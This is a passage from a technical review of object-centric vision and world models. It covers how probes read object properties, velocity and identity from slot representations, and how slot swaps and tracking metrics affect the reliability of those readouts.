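Readouts of the altered object were often much worse, even though the scores exclude any property that the alteration itself affected (color and material for a recolored or repainted object, and shape for the triangle). The drop therefore came from properties that should have been as easy to see as before. For example, the probe could get the shape or position of a repainted cube wrong, although neither had changed.

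Either the probe or the slots could be causing the errors. If the slot still encoded the cube's position but in a slightly different way, a new probe might recover it. Dittadi and colleagues retrained their probes on the altered scenes and saw no significant improvement. They take this to suggest that the slots themselves had deteriorated and would be hard to repair afterwards.

A detail in the appendix weakens this conclusion. When Dittadi and colleagues retrained the probes on scenes with one altered object, they used only the unchanged objects. The retrained probes were therefore never trained on the slot of a repainted cube, so it isn't surprising that they read it no better. The experiment shows that training on the other objects in the scene doesn't help, but it leaves open whether training on labeled examples of the altered object would.

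Tests that changed the whole scene are more informative on this point, because in those tests the probes trained on all objects. Dittadi and colleagues covered part of the image with a gray square, enlarged its central part, or put more objects into the CLEVR scenes than the models had seen in training. Readouts got worse by about as much as they had for single altered objects. Retraining the probes helped slightly but did not restore the original scores. For these changes, at least, some of the damage seems to be in the slots. Some of it may also be unavoidable, since the image doesn't show the shape of an object hidden behind a gray square.

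A person inspecting a plan may trust a bad readout because the mask is good. If someone puts a ball with a wave pattern on the table, its mask may fit well and the readouts for the red and blue balls may be correct, which would make the whole display look trustworthy. The position given for the patterned ball could still be wrong. A category probe can also choose only among the values it learned, so it has to label a triangle as an ellipse, a square or a heart.

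Reconstruction error may give some warning of unreliable readouts. In many cases a new color or texture raised it significantly while FG-ARI hardly changed. One could compare each slot's decoded picture with the camera image and distrust the readouts for objects that the decoder reconstructs poorly. Dittadi and colleagues did not test such a check, and it would work only for the present frame, since a predicted frame has no camera image to compare with. It could also raise false alarms, because slots can be readable even when the reconstructions of textured objects are blurred.

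### Why readable properties can still be mixed

Accurate readouts of shape and color do not mean that a slot stores them separately. Take a slot with only two numbers, and let c stand for an object's color and h for its shape:

s₁ = c + h and s₂ = c − h

A linear probe can recover both color and shape exactly, since c = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and h = (s₁ − s₂)/2, but s₁ and s₂ each depend on both properties. If an error adds 0.2 to s₁, both readouts shift by 0.1. A world model that predicts s₁ slightly wrong would therefore make an object appear to change in both color and shape. Changing s₁ to edit the shape will also change the color.

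In SlotAug, Kim and colleagues repeatedly moved an object up and down by adjusting its slot. When the model was trained without a loss that penalizes slots for not returning to their starting values, the object's color or texture gradually drifted, although the instructions concerned only its position. After eight round trips, the average difference between the original slot and the final one was 39.7 without this loss and 0.25 with it. The loss made the edits reversible, but it did not assign particular numbers in the slot to particular properties.

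*Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (Majellaro, Collu and colleagues, 2025) presents DISA, a model designed to keep an object's properties in separate parts of its slot. Each slot reserves 32 numbers for texture, 32 for shape, two for position and two for scale. Texture here includes color and material.

Position and scale come from an earlier method, Invariant Slot Attention, which computes them directly from the attention weights. If Wᵢ is a slot's weight for image location i, with coordinates gᵢ, and a slot's weights add up to 1, then:

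position p = Σᵢ Wᵢ gᵢ and scale = √(Σᵢ Wᵢ (gᵢ − p)²)

The position is the average of the image locations the slot attends to, weighted by attention, and the scale is how far those locations spread around it. The formula for scale also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero later. The model then describes the object's features in coordinates relative to this center and scale, so the rest of the slot has less need to encode either. Finding where the attention is centered in the image doesn't require a probe. This readout is only as good as the attention weights, however, and if a slot attends to half the table as well as the red ball, the position will be somewhere between them.

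To separate shape from texture, DISA gives different parts of the network different inputs. A Sobel filter, which responds to sharp changes in brightness, extracts the image's edges. The shape encoder receives only these edges, while the texture encoder receives the original image. One decoder produces the object's mask from the shape numbers alone, so they must contain enough information about its outline. Another decoder reconstructs the object from both shape and texture, so the texture numbers don't have to repeat the shape. An additional loss discourages unnecessary variation between slots.

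Majellaro and colleagues tested the separation of shape and texture with ordinary and inverse probes. An ordinary probe predicts color from the texture numbers or shape from the shape numbers. An inverse probe is trained to predict color from the shape numbers or shape from the texture numbers, and should fail if the separation worked. All the probes were MLPs with one hidden layer. They paired slots with objects by matching masks.

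The ordinary probes were nearly perfect on Tetrominoes, Multi-dSprites and CLEVR6. On the first two datasets, the inverse probes did about as well as random guessing on categories, and R² for color in Multi-dSprites was negative. On CLEVR6, only the texture numbers contained color information, but they also contained some shape information. The shape numbers contained some information about material, probably because the Sobel filter keeps the edges of highlights and reflections on shiny metal. On CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with much more complex materials, information leaked in both directions and even the ordinary probes were less accurate.

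Majellaro and colleagues also intervened on the slots by swapping texture numbers between objects and decoding the result. On Tetrominoes, the pieces swapped colors but kept their shapes and positions. The swap also looked accurate on CLEVR6, which they had not expected given the leakage there. The decoder may not use some of the leaked information, even though an inverse probe can find it. Belinkov describes the same difference in language models between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses.

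The main benefit for inspection is knowing in advance which part of a slot should determine a readout. If the separation holds, a shape probe given only the 32 shape numbers can't use color as a shortcut. It might also work better on a ball in an unfamiliar color, since changing the color leaves many edges in place, but Majellaro and colleagues probed only ordinary test scenes. Unfamiliar textures would be harder, because a painted wave pattern has many edges of its own.

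### Slots in photographs

In photographs, objects have more varied textures and less obvious boundaries than in synthetic scenes, and there is no simulator record of their properties. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) introduced DINOSAUR to deal with such images. It trains slots to reconstruct the features that DINO, a pretrained vision network, computes for image patches. These features reflect what is in a patch more than its exact colors, so patches of one object tend to have similar features even when they look different.

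Seitzer and colleagues followed Dittadi and colleagues' probing procedure on COCO, a set of photographs with labeled objects. Linear probes and small MLPs predicted each object's class, out of 80, and the two image coordinates of its center. Since the models had only seven slots, the test included only the six largest objects in each photograph. DINOSAUR's class accuracy was 25% higher than ordinary Slot Attention's. It was also better on the vertical coordinate but about equal on the horizontal one.

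Slot Attention's competitive result on horizontal position may reflect the test more than the quality of its slots. On MOVi-C, a dataset of rendered scenes with realistic objects, its FG-ARI was 43.8, the same as for cutting every image into fixed blocks, while DINOSAUR reached 68.6. If Slot Attention's slots on COCO also stand for fixed regions, each one effectively predicts a different constant position. Loss matching can then pair a slot from the left of the image with an object on the left, which raises R² even if no slot has found an object. Seitzer and colleagues do not examine this possibility for COCO, where scores with mask matching would help to settle it.

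DINOSAUR's own position readouts were slightly worse with a Transformer decoder than with an MLP decoder, perhaps because the Transformer version often puts several separate objects into one slot. For example, if one slot holds two people at opposite ends of a bench, a single predicted center can't be right for both.

### Asking a language model about the slots

Probes need labels for every property, which makes them laborious to extend to the varied content of photographs. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) replaces them with a language model that receives the image only as slots and answers questions about it.

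Training has two stages, and the slot model stays fixed throughout. In the first, a small MLP learns from about 558,000 examples to translate each slot into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. In the second, the MLP and the language model train together on about 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The system can then answer questions from many existing tests without further training. Singh and colleagues ran every experiment with two language models, Phi2 with about 3 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 7 billion.

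The test called GQA sorts its questions by type. Attribute questions concern properties or positions, such as the color of a ball. Category questions ask what kind of thing an object is, existence questions whether it is there at all, and relation questions how one object relates to another. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Slot model | Attribute | Category | Existence | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
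| DINOSAURv2 | 57.6 | 45.3 | 78.0 | 47.0 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 56.8 | 43.2 | 80.0 | 45.5 |
| SPOT | 57.2 | 42.5 | 75.1 | 43.2 |
| Slot Diffusion | 57.4 | 39.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 |
| StableLSD | 56.7 | 43.4 | 75.2 | 44.2 |
| mFRESA | 59.1 | 46.7 | 77.6 | 47.2 |

DINOSAURv2 uses features from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, and FT-DINOSAUR also fine-tunes the network that computes them. Slot Diffusion and StableLSD reconstruct the image itself with a diffusion model. Singh and colleagues' own mFRESA reconstructs the image, the DINOv2 features and a description of local edges. It came first on three of the four types.

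The models differ least on attribute questions, the type closest to what probing tests, with only 2.4 points between the best and the worst. A yes-or-no guess is often right, which inflates scores on existence questions. Language models can also guess many answers from the wording of the question. When Singh and colleagues replaced the slots with random noise, Phi2 still answered 38.2% of all GQA questions correctly. It reached 53.9% with mFRESA's seven slots and 57.8% with DINOv2's features for 196 image patches, so the slots provided most of the patches' gain over noise.

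The slots did less well on SugarCrepe, a test in which the system has to choose between a correct caption and a false one that may, for example, swap the attributes of two objects. With Phi2, mFRESA's slots scored 77.3%, against 82.1% for the DINOv2 patches and 49.4% for noise. One would hope for an advantage here, because a representation that keeps each object's color with the object should help.

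Singh and colleagues also found that mask quality was a poor guide to accuracy. Among four models based on DINOv2, FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks but the lowest score on a general question test, and the rank correlation between mask quality and score was −0.2. With only four models, this is practically no evidence of a relationship in either direction. The contrast with Dittadi and colleagues' strong correlation may still be real, because the two tests treat split objects differently. A probe reads each slot alone, so it is less accurate when an object is divided between two slots, whereas a language model reads all the slots together and can combine the parts. The language model is also a far stronger probe than any MLP, so its accuracy is weak evidence that a single slot describes a single object.

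### Do the answers come from the right slots?

To check where the answers came from, Singh and colleagues built a set of 10,000 GQA questions with masks of the objects that each question concerns. They measured how strongly the system's output responds to small changes in each slot, using gradients, and selected the K slots with the strongest effect, where K is the number of relevant objects. Their score, attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA), then compares the masks of these slots with the true objects:

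AwGA = (1/N) Σ (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × overlap

Overlap is defined as in mBO. A wrong answer counts as 0, and a right answer counts only to the extent that the most influential slots cover the right region. If the system correctly answers "red" for the ball but the most influential slot covers the table, the question adds almost nothing to the score.

With Phi2, mFRESA answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, and its AwGA was 13.9%. Dividing AwGA by accuracy gives the average overlap for correct answers, about 21%. The same calculation gives between 18% and 24% for the other models with either language model. In one example, SPOT and StableLSD both led to a correct answer even though the most influential slots were the wrong ones.

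Imperfect masks partly explain these figures, which seem to count against reading an object's properties from its own slot. Even a correctly chosen slot may cover its object imperfectly. A version of the score that ignores which slots influenced the answer was much higher for mFRESA, at 39.2%, or about 58% per correct answer. Slightly more than half of the drop from 67.6% to 13.9% therefore comes from imperfect masks, and the rest appeared when the score also took the choice of slots into account.

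The method for choosing the slots is uncertain. With integrated gradients, which add up the effect of a slot along a path from a neutral starting value, mFRESA's AwGA fell from 13.9% to 9.5%, and the other models' scores fell by similar proportions. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.77, but the scores themselves evidently depend on the method. A gradient also measures only how the output responds to a tiny change. A more direct test would replace the ball's slot with one from another image and check whether the answer about the ball's color changes. Singh and colleagues do not report the overlap for randomly chosen slots, so it is hard to say how much better than chance 21% is.

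## SAVi: following one object through a video, its velocity and slot swaps

All the readouts so far came from slots of single images. To see how the red ball moves, we have to find its slot again in the next frame, which is hard with Slot Attention because it starts from new random slots every time. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed et al., 2022) introduced SAVi (Slot Attention for Video), which carries the slots over from one frame to the next. We can then read an object's path and velocity from the positions in one slot, as long as the slot stays with that object. If two slots swap objects, each path combines positions from both objects, and the readouts show false movement.

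### Predicting and correcting the slots

SAVi processes each frame in two steps. A corrector, which is ordinary Slot Attention, updates the slots with the features of the current frame. A predictor then turns the updated slots into a guess at the slots for the next frame, and the next correction starts from this guess instead of from random values:

corrected slots at frame t = Slot Attention(features of frame t, predicted slots for frame t)

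predicted slots for frame t+1 = Predictor(corrected slots at frame t)

Suppose slot 1 holds the red ball at 10 cm, and in the next frame the ball is at 11 cm. Slot 1 still encodes a red ball near 10 cm, so the ball's features score higher against slot 1 than against slot 2, and slot 1 binds to the ball again. The predictor is a Transformer in which each slot can use information from all the others, so it can in principle represent a collision. Like Slot Attention, it treats all slots alike. The order of the slots is therefore arbitrary, but it stays the same from frame to frame as long as nothing disrupts the binding.

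The effect is clear on CATER, a set of videos of simple moving solids. FG-ARI computed over whole videos was 7.3% for Slot Attention applied to each frame separately and 92.8% for SAVi. MONet, also applied frame by frame, scored 41.2%, perhaps because it masks out objects one at a time, in an order that tends to be similar across frames.

### Location cues and optical flow

SAVi did much worse on MOVi++, a set of simulated videos with scanned household objects in front of photographic backgrounds. When Kipf and colleagues trained it on MOVi++ the same way they had on CATER, the slots ended up covering fixed regions of the image, such as rectangular patches or stripes. They made two changes to prevent this.

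SAVi takes a cue about each object in the first frame, such as its outline, a box around it or a point at its center. A small network turns each cue into the starting value of one slot, so we know which slot represents which object, at least at the start. For example, a person who wants to follow the red ball can mark its center and know which slot starts with that ball.

A center point worked about as well as a full outline. On MOVi++, points gave an FG-ARI of 78.3% and a mean overlap (mIoU) of 43.5%, while outlines gave 70.4% and 43.0%. Here, mIoU compares an object's true mask with the mask of the slot that received its cue, so it falls if a different slot ends up following the object. FG-ARI ignores which slot follows which object. When Kipf and colleagues added random errors to the points, neither score fell until the errors reached about 20% of the average object's size. Beyond that,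 mIoU fell faster than FG-ARI, which means slots were still following objects but increasingly the wrong ones.

The model has to learn the link between cue and object. The preprint of *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021) describes a test in which only one of 11 slots received a cue during training. The model treated that slot like the randomly initialized ones, and the cue did not determine which object the slot followed. Training with cues for up to six objects worked better, although the link weakened as the number of objects without cues grew.

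The other change was to train SAVi to draw optical flow, the direction and distance that each pixel moves between frames, instead of the image itself. All parts of a sliding shoe move roughly the same way, however complicated its texture, so flow separates it from the background. Training on flow was essential on MOVi++. Flow estimated by another unsupervised model worked practically as well as the simulator's true flow, so the method does not depend on having a simulator. Clustering the pixels by their flow and location reached an mIoU of only 9.3%, so motion alone was not enough.

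An object at rest in front of a fixed camera has no optical flow, which limits what SAVi can learn from videos in which many objects stand still. A trained model can still find objects in a single image. In the preprint, Kipf and colleagues gave SAVi the first frame of each MOVi++ video twice in a row, and it separated the objects with an FG-ARI of 88.7%.

### SAVi++ and a readout of bounding boxes

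Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues (2022), in *SAVi++*, trained a larger version of SAVi to predict the distance of each pixel from the camera, either together with flow or alone. Distance is informative even when nothing moves. They compared the models on three sets of videos with realistic objects. In MOVi-C all objects can move, in MOVi-D most of them rest on the ground, and in MOVi-E the camera moves as well. The mIoU scores, in percent, were:

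| | MOVi-C | MOVi-D | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-frame boxes, never moved | 12.3 | 42.8 | 32.9 |
| SAVi | 43.1 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| SAVi++ | 45.2 | 48.3 | 47.1 |

As the top row shows, repeating the boxes from the first frame beats SAVi by 20 points and comes within six points of SAVi++ where most objects are static. A good average can therefore hide poor tracking of the few objects that move, which matter most when inspecting a plan.

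Elsayed and colleagues also published a direct readout of an object property from video slots. Using driving videos from the Waymo Open dataset, they trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units to predict the corners of each object's bounding box from its slot. They blocked the error signal from reaching the slots, so the MLP worked as a probe even though it was trained alongside SAVi++. No matching was necessary, because each slot had received the box of a known object in the first frame. The test sequences had ten frames and lasted about two seconds:

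| | Error of object center, % of image diagonal | Box overlap, % |
|---|---|---|
| First-frame boxes, never moved | 5.0 | 44.3 |
| SAVi, trained on depth | 24.7 | 10.3 |
| SAVi++ | 4.4 | 49.7 |
| Same architecture, trained directly on boxes | 1.1 | 67.6 |

The center error comes from the masks and the box overlap from the probe. On both measures, SAVi++ is only slightly better than boxes that never move. An error of 4.4% is about 10 pixels in an image 192 pixels wide. SAVi++ also started with the true boxes, so the probe could reach an overlap of around 44% from a slot that only preserved its first box. The last row of the table shows that slots of the same design can hold much more accurate positions when training requires it. The supervised CLEVR experiment showed the same for still images. The overlap for SAVi++ was also higher for cars (52.5%) than for pedestrians (27.0%).

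A bounding box gives an object's position and size in the image but not its color or shape, and a single box doesn't give its velocity.

### Why a still frame does not determine velocity

A photograph of the table may show the red ball at 12 cm, but not whether it is rolling left, rolling right or lying still. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turn this observation into a short proof. Let q stand for the positions of everything in the scene. A renderer without motion blur draws the image from q alone, and the encoder E sees only the image, so the representation z is

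z = E(g(q))

where g is the renderer. Velocity does not appear in the formula. Two scenes with the same positions and opposite velocities have the same z, and no probe can tell them apart, however large the encoder or the probe. The only exception is a scene in which position gives velocity away, for example if every ball on the left half of the table happens to roll right. The argument covers slots computed from one image too, since the random numbers that start them contain no information about the balls.

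Zhang and colleagues tested this on LeWM, a world model that encodes each frame as a single vector. They used its released versions for four simulated tasks, including PushT, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Linear probes on single frames predicted positions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, but every R² for velocity was slightly below 0. A high score for position is therefore no evidence that velocity is readable.

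The missing information also affects predictions. If a ball at 12 cm is equally likely to go to 11 or to 13, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes' representations. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by starting PushT twice from identical images with opposite velocities, after changing the simulator's damping so that objects would keep moving. The true paths ended up more than 230 pixels apart. LeWM's two rollouts separated by less than 1% as much and got the direction right 47.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

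### Three sources of velocity

The simplest way to estimate velocity is to subtract successive position readouts. This requires no new probe, but it amplifies errors. If the errors in two frames are independent and typically of size σ, the error of the difference is √2 σ. For balls spread evenly over a table 60 cm wide, an R² of 0.95 for position corresponds to a typical error of 3.9 cm, or 5.5 cm for a difference. That is much larger than the movement of a ball that travels 1 cm per frame. Dividing the movement over ten frames by ten would reduce the error to about 0.55 cm per frame, but could hide a collision. Neighboring frames look alike, so their errors probably cancel in part, and real readouts may be better than this calculation suggests. Still, the amplified error may help to explain why linear probes on three successive LeWM frames also failed to read velocity in all four tasks.

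Velocity probes can score misleadingly well when nearly identical neighboring frames land in both the training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues at first split single frames at random and got a spurious R² of about 0.86 for this reason. Splitting the data by whole episodes removed the effect.

A recurrent state is a second possible source of velocity information. A SAVi slot depends on all the frames so far, so the proof about single images doesn't apply to it. When SAVi is trained to output optical flow, its slots must contain some information about motion, because the decoder produces each object's flow from that object's slot alone. Averaging this flow over the ball's mask would probably give the ball's velocity in the image without a probe. Kipf and colleagues scored SAVi by its masks, so their results don't show how accurate this readout would be. A version of SAVi++ trained only on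 depth has less need to keep velocity in its slots.

Good tracking does not show that the slots contain velocity. In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the predictor from SlotContrast, a more recent video model, and started each frame from an exact copy of the previous slots. On YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos, the FG-ARI was 36.6 with copying and 36.3 with the learned predictor. Apparently Slot Attention can find an object that has moved a little without a prediction of its new position. This works only while new camera frames keep arriving, because in a rollout, copying the slots would leave every ball where it is.

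Explicit motion variables are the third source. Song, Kim and colleagues, in *OCK*, a paper from the ICCV conference in 2025, add what they call Object-Centric Kinematics to the slots. A convolutional network locates the center of each object in the image, and the model computes the rest from successive centers:

velocity vₜ = λ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) and acceleration aₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁

Here p is the position and λ is a learned scale. A pretrained SAVi produces the slots, and a Transformer predicts the next slots from the slots and motion variables of several frames. The Joint-OCK variant attaches the motion variables to the slots, while in Cross-OCK the slots attend to them. Both variants can also receive a position extrapolated by assuming that the object keeps its current velocity.

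Song and colleagues compared OCK with SlotFormer, which predicts future slots from past slots alone. With Cross-OCK, the FG-ARI of the predicted masks rose from 0.452 to 0.563 on MOVi-A, which has simple solids, and from 0.235 to 0.430 on MOVi-D. On MOVi-E, which has a moving camera, the gain was negligible, from 0.368 to 0.380. Image quality also improved. On MOVi-A, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) was 25.2 with slots alone, 27.5 with motion variables and 27.6 with the extrapolated position added, so most of the benefit evidently came from including the motion variables.

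These scores measure images and masks, not how close v is to an object's true velocity. The numbers in v are not in centimeters per frame, because the centers pass through a small network before the subtraction and λ is learned. They also describe motion in the image, so a ball rolling straight toward the camera would seem almost still. Anyone who wants to read v would first have to calibrate it against known velocities.

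Zhang and colleagues propose a similar division for models without slots. Their TI-JEPA computes a pose code from each frame and a motion code from the differences between pose codes over three frames. The network for the motion code has no constant terms, so a frozen image gives a motion code of zero. Probes on three successive pose codes predict the pusher's velocity in PushT with an R² of 0.396, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. This is a large improvement, but the readout is still rather poor. In tasks that required stopping at a goal, TI-JEPA ended 55% closer to the goal than a comparable model without a motion code on a pendulum, and 64% closer on a cart with a pole.

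A recurrent predictor of the same size matched or beat TI-JEPA's rollout accuracy on two of three simulated systems and did worse on the third. Zhang and colleagues argue for the explicit code mainly because it lets one examine position and motion separately, whereas a recurrent state mixes them. They overstate this slightly when they say that a recurrent state cannot be queried for either quantity, since one can train a probe on any vector. But with an explicit code, one knows in advance where the motion should be encoded.

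No published study appears to have trained a velocity probe on the slots of SAVi or SAVi++ and compared its readouts with true velocities. In the closest test, which used models without slots, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) trained linear probes for the velocity of single objects in CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding solids. Although the models, versions of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, process several frames together, the probes' R² reaches only about 0.2 in the paper's charts. It is not known whether slots would do better, but this would be fairly easy to test on simulated videos.

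### A slot swap, step by step

Differences between positions are only meaningful if both positions belong to the same object. Suppose ball A rolls right by 1 cm per frame, ball B rolls left by 1 cm per frame, and the position probe makes no errors at all. At frame 3, the two slots exchange their balls:

| Frame | Ball A | Ball B | Slot 1 reads | Slot 2 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
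| 2 | 11 | 19 | 11 | 19 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 13 |

The positions from slot 1 are 10, 11, 18 and 17 cm. The differences are 1, 7 and −1, so ball A seems to leap 7 cm to the right and then turn around, although neither ball did this. The velocity of −1 at frame 4 is correct, but for ball B. Motion variables like those in OCK would carry this error forward. With λ set to 1, slot 1's acceleration would be 6 at frame 3 and −8 at frame 4, and extrapolating from frame 3 would put the object at 18 + 7 = 25, although the ball now in the slot moves to 17.

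Whether an evaluation detects the swap depends on how slots are matched to balls. If the experimenter matches them afresh in each frame, slot 1 belongs to A in frames 1 and 2 and to B in frames 3 and 4. Every readout then agrees exactly with its ball, so the reported error is zero. If the experimenter keeps the match from the first frame, slots 1 and 2 each have an error of 6 at frame 3 and 4 at frame 4. A compromise is to match whole tracks, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they tested SAVi++ without cues. Pairing slot 1 with A for all four frames gives a total error of 6 + 4 = 10, and pairing it with B gives 10 + 8 = 18, so slot 1 is matched to A and the reported error includes the errors after the swap.

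Someone inspecting a plan has to keep the first match between slots and objects, so an accuracy computed by matching them again in every frame overstates how reliable the display is for that person.

They do have some protection, because a swap exchanges everything in the slots. If ball A is red and ball B is blue, slot 1's color readout changes from red to blue in the same frame as its position jumps. A real collision can reverse a ball's velocity, but it doesn't change the ball's color or move it 7 cm in one frame. This check fails when the balls look alike and come close together. Suppose two identical balls are at 14 and 16, both appear at 15 in the next frame, and then they are at 14 and 16 again. They may have passed each other at different distances from the camera, or they may have bounced. Each ball's path depends on which happened, and neither color nor a jump in position can settle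 it.

### What makes slots swap

Occlusion is the best documented cause of slot swaps. Kipf and colleagues show a heavily occluded scene in which SAVi loses track of objects and swaps their identities, although it correctly handled another occlusion with a similar-looking object. When a ball disappears behind a box, the frame contains no features of the ball, but its slot still gets a full-sized update, as any spare slot does. The slot is then likely to drift toward something visible, and a different slot may bind to the ball when it reappears.

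*Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, which introduced SlotContrast, shows such reassignments in real videos where one object almost completely covered another. The model tested was an improved version of VideoSAUR, an earlier model trained on pretrained features. Nazirjonov and colleagues point out that VideoSAUR has no explicit constraint that keeps slot identities stable, so its users may have to match slots between frames afterwards.

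Spare slots are another cause of swaps. A model with more slots than the scene has objects tends to use all of them, for example by dividing one object between two slots. A slot can then move from one object to a part of another. Slots also change objects when something leaves the picture. Elsayed and colleagues observed that SAVi++ often followed a car until it left the frame, and that the freed slot then tended to bind to a new object. Reusing slots is sensible when their number is fixed, but someone who still reads the slot as "the car" will get the position of something else.

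### Counting identity switches

FG-ARI over a whole video falls when slots swap, but how far it falls depends mainly on when the swap happens. Suppose a 24-frame video shows two balls of equal size, and the masks are perfect in every frame. A swap halfway through lowers the score to about 0, while a swap just before the last frame lowers it only to 0.84. In both cases, someone who wants to know where the red ball ends up would get the wrong ball.

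*Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) adopts measures from multi-object tracking. A slot's mask matches an object if their overlap exceeds 0.5. The benchmark counts missed objects, false detections and identity switches, and divides each count by the number of true masks. MOTA, the combined score, is 100% minus the sum of these error rates. In the four-frame example, with good masks, each ball undergoes one switch, which gives two switches for eight true masks and a MOTA of 75%. If the video continued to frame 24 without further errors, MOTA would be 96%, even though both slots had held the wrong ball for 22 frames, so the separate count of switches is more informative here.

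*iSEE* (2026) uses a measure designed for occlusions, called same-slot return. When an object disappears completely and comes back, the measure checks whether the same slot holds it in the last frame before and the first frame after in which at least half of the object is visible. The result doesn't depend on the length of the video. Whole-video scores barely change when an object returns in a different slot, since the object is visible in most frames. Same-slot return misses swaps that happen without a complete occlusion, such as the one in the table above.

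IDF1, another tracking measure, assigns each slot to one object for the whole video and measures how often the assignment holds. It would be 50% in the four-frame example. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) reports IDF1 scores for SlotContrast of 29.7 on MOVi-C, 24.0 on MOVi-D and 8.7 on YouTube-VIS. Poor masks also lower IDF1, so not all of the shortfall comes from swaps. Even so, with scores this low, it isn't safe to assume that a slot in a real video stays with its object.

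Li and colleagues propose a measure that needs no labels, the Hungarian identity ratio. They match the slots of neighboring frames by the similarity of their vectors and count how often a slot's best match has the same number. The ratio was 1.0 on YouTube-VIS for the version of SlotContrast that copies its slots forward. The ratio compares slots only with each other, not with the true objects, so even a perfect score can miss a slot that slides from one object to another over several frames while resembling its predecessor at each step. The measure would catch the abrupt swap in the table and is probably most useful for detecting swaps of that kind.

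### Keeping the slots in order

The simplest remedy for slot swaps is to start each frame from the previous frame's slots, and one can add this to a model made for still images. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, do this in ObjectZero, an agent that plans with a slot-based world model. ObjectZero gets its slots from SLATE or DINOSAUR, two frozen image models that cannot guarantee a fixed order. In training, the world model's prediction for slot 1 has to match slot 1 of the next frame, so if the slots swapped, the model would learn that a red ball turns into a blue one. Vakhitov and colleagues don't measure how often slots still swap. ObjectZero performed about as well as a comparable agent without slots on two robot tasks, so the order was at least consistent enough for learning to plan there.

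Li and colleagues give a sense of how much carrying slots forward can matter by comparing SlotContrast with a model that finds objects in each frame independently. When scored one image at a time on YouTube-VIS, the two had nearly equal ARI, 41.9 for SlotContrast and 41.7 for the independent model. Over whole videos, SlotContrast scored 32.1 and the independent model scored 12.1. The independent model found the objects but assigned them to different slots from frame to frame.

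SlotContrast adds a training loss that directly rewards stable slots. For slot i, the version that compares slots within one video is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(sᵢ at t−1, sᵢ at t)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(sᵢ at t−1, sₖ at t)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. Suppose there are two slots, τ is 0.1, and slot 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to its own successor and 0.3 to slot 2's. The loss is then (0.3 − 0.9)/0.1 = −6. If the balls swap slots, the similarities change places and the loss is +6. Training therefore favors slots that resemble themselves in the next frame and differ from all the others.

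A model can satisfy this version without tracking anything if its slots start with very different values and keep those differences whatever the video shows. SlotContrast therefore also compares each slot with the slots of all other videos in the training batch. Slot 1 has the same learned starting value in every video, so that value can't distinguish slot 1 in one video from slot 1 in another, and the slots have to encode something specific to their objects.

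The comparison across videos accounts for most of the improvement on MOVi-C, measured here by FG-ARI over whole videos:

| Training loss | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of features only | 49.7 | 79.8 | 35.3 |
| With comparison within each video | 54.8 | 78.7 | 35.7 |
| With comparison across videos | 69.3 | 82.9 | 38.0 |

The gain is large on MOVi-C but only about three points on the other two datasets. Some of the gain may come from better masks rather than fewer swaps, since the SlotContrast paper finds that the loss also improves the separation of objects within single frames. In a test restricted to completely occluded objects, which is closer to the problem of swaps, the mean best overlap rose from 16% to 21%, so most of the difficulty with disappearing objects remains.

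Newer methods treat identity as a separate problem. Li and colleagues' own system finds objects in each frame from pretrained features, then uses Hungarian matching to connect slots with similar vectors across frames. The tracking step has no learned parameters, and they report an ARI gain of 15.7 points on MOVi-D. *Dual-State Slot Attention* adds a state for identity that is separate from appearance. Its IDF1 on YouTube-VIS was 28.7, compared with 8.7 for SlotContrast, but on MOVi-C the difference was within the variation between training runs.

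Training slots to be stable may make velocity harder to read from them. SlotContrast's loss, which is meant to reduce slot swaps, favors slots that change little from frame to frame. This suits color and shape, but a moving ball's position changes constantly, and its velocity can reverse in a single frame when it hits something. Slots must encode position to reconstruct each frame, but nothing in SlotContrast's training specifically requires them to encode velocity. Comparing velocity probes on slots trained with and without the loss would show whether it makes velocity harder to read.

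## SlotFormer: reading the properties of objects in predicted futures

SAVi needs a new camera frame at every step to keep its slots on their objects. To inspect a plan, we need slots for future frames. In *SlotFormer*, Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer to predict such slots from the slots of past frames. The predicted slots have the same format as encoded ones, so in principle anything that reads an encoded slot can also read a predicted one. But errors accumulate over a rollout, so a readout that works on the present frame may fail ten frames later.

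### From six frames to the next one

Wu and colleagues first train a slot model, usually SAVi, on videos, and then train the Transformer on its slots. On OBJ3D, a set of videos in which a ball rolls into several resting solids, the Transformer receives six slots from each of six frames. A linear map turns each of these 36 slots into an input vector, and the model adds a code to the vector for the frame the slot came from.

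All slots in a frame get the same time code, and there is no code for the slot's number. The Transformer can therefore distinguish frame 2 from frame 5, but it treats slot 1 and slot 2 alike, as Slot Attention does. Every slot can attend to every other slot in all six frames. To predict the red ball, the Transformer can estimate the ball's velocity from its earlier slots and use the blue ball's slots to estimate whether the two will collide.

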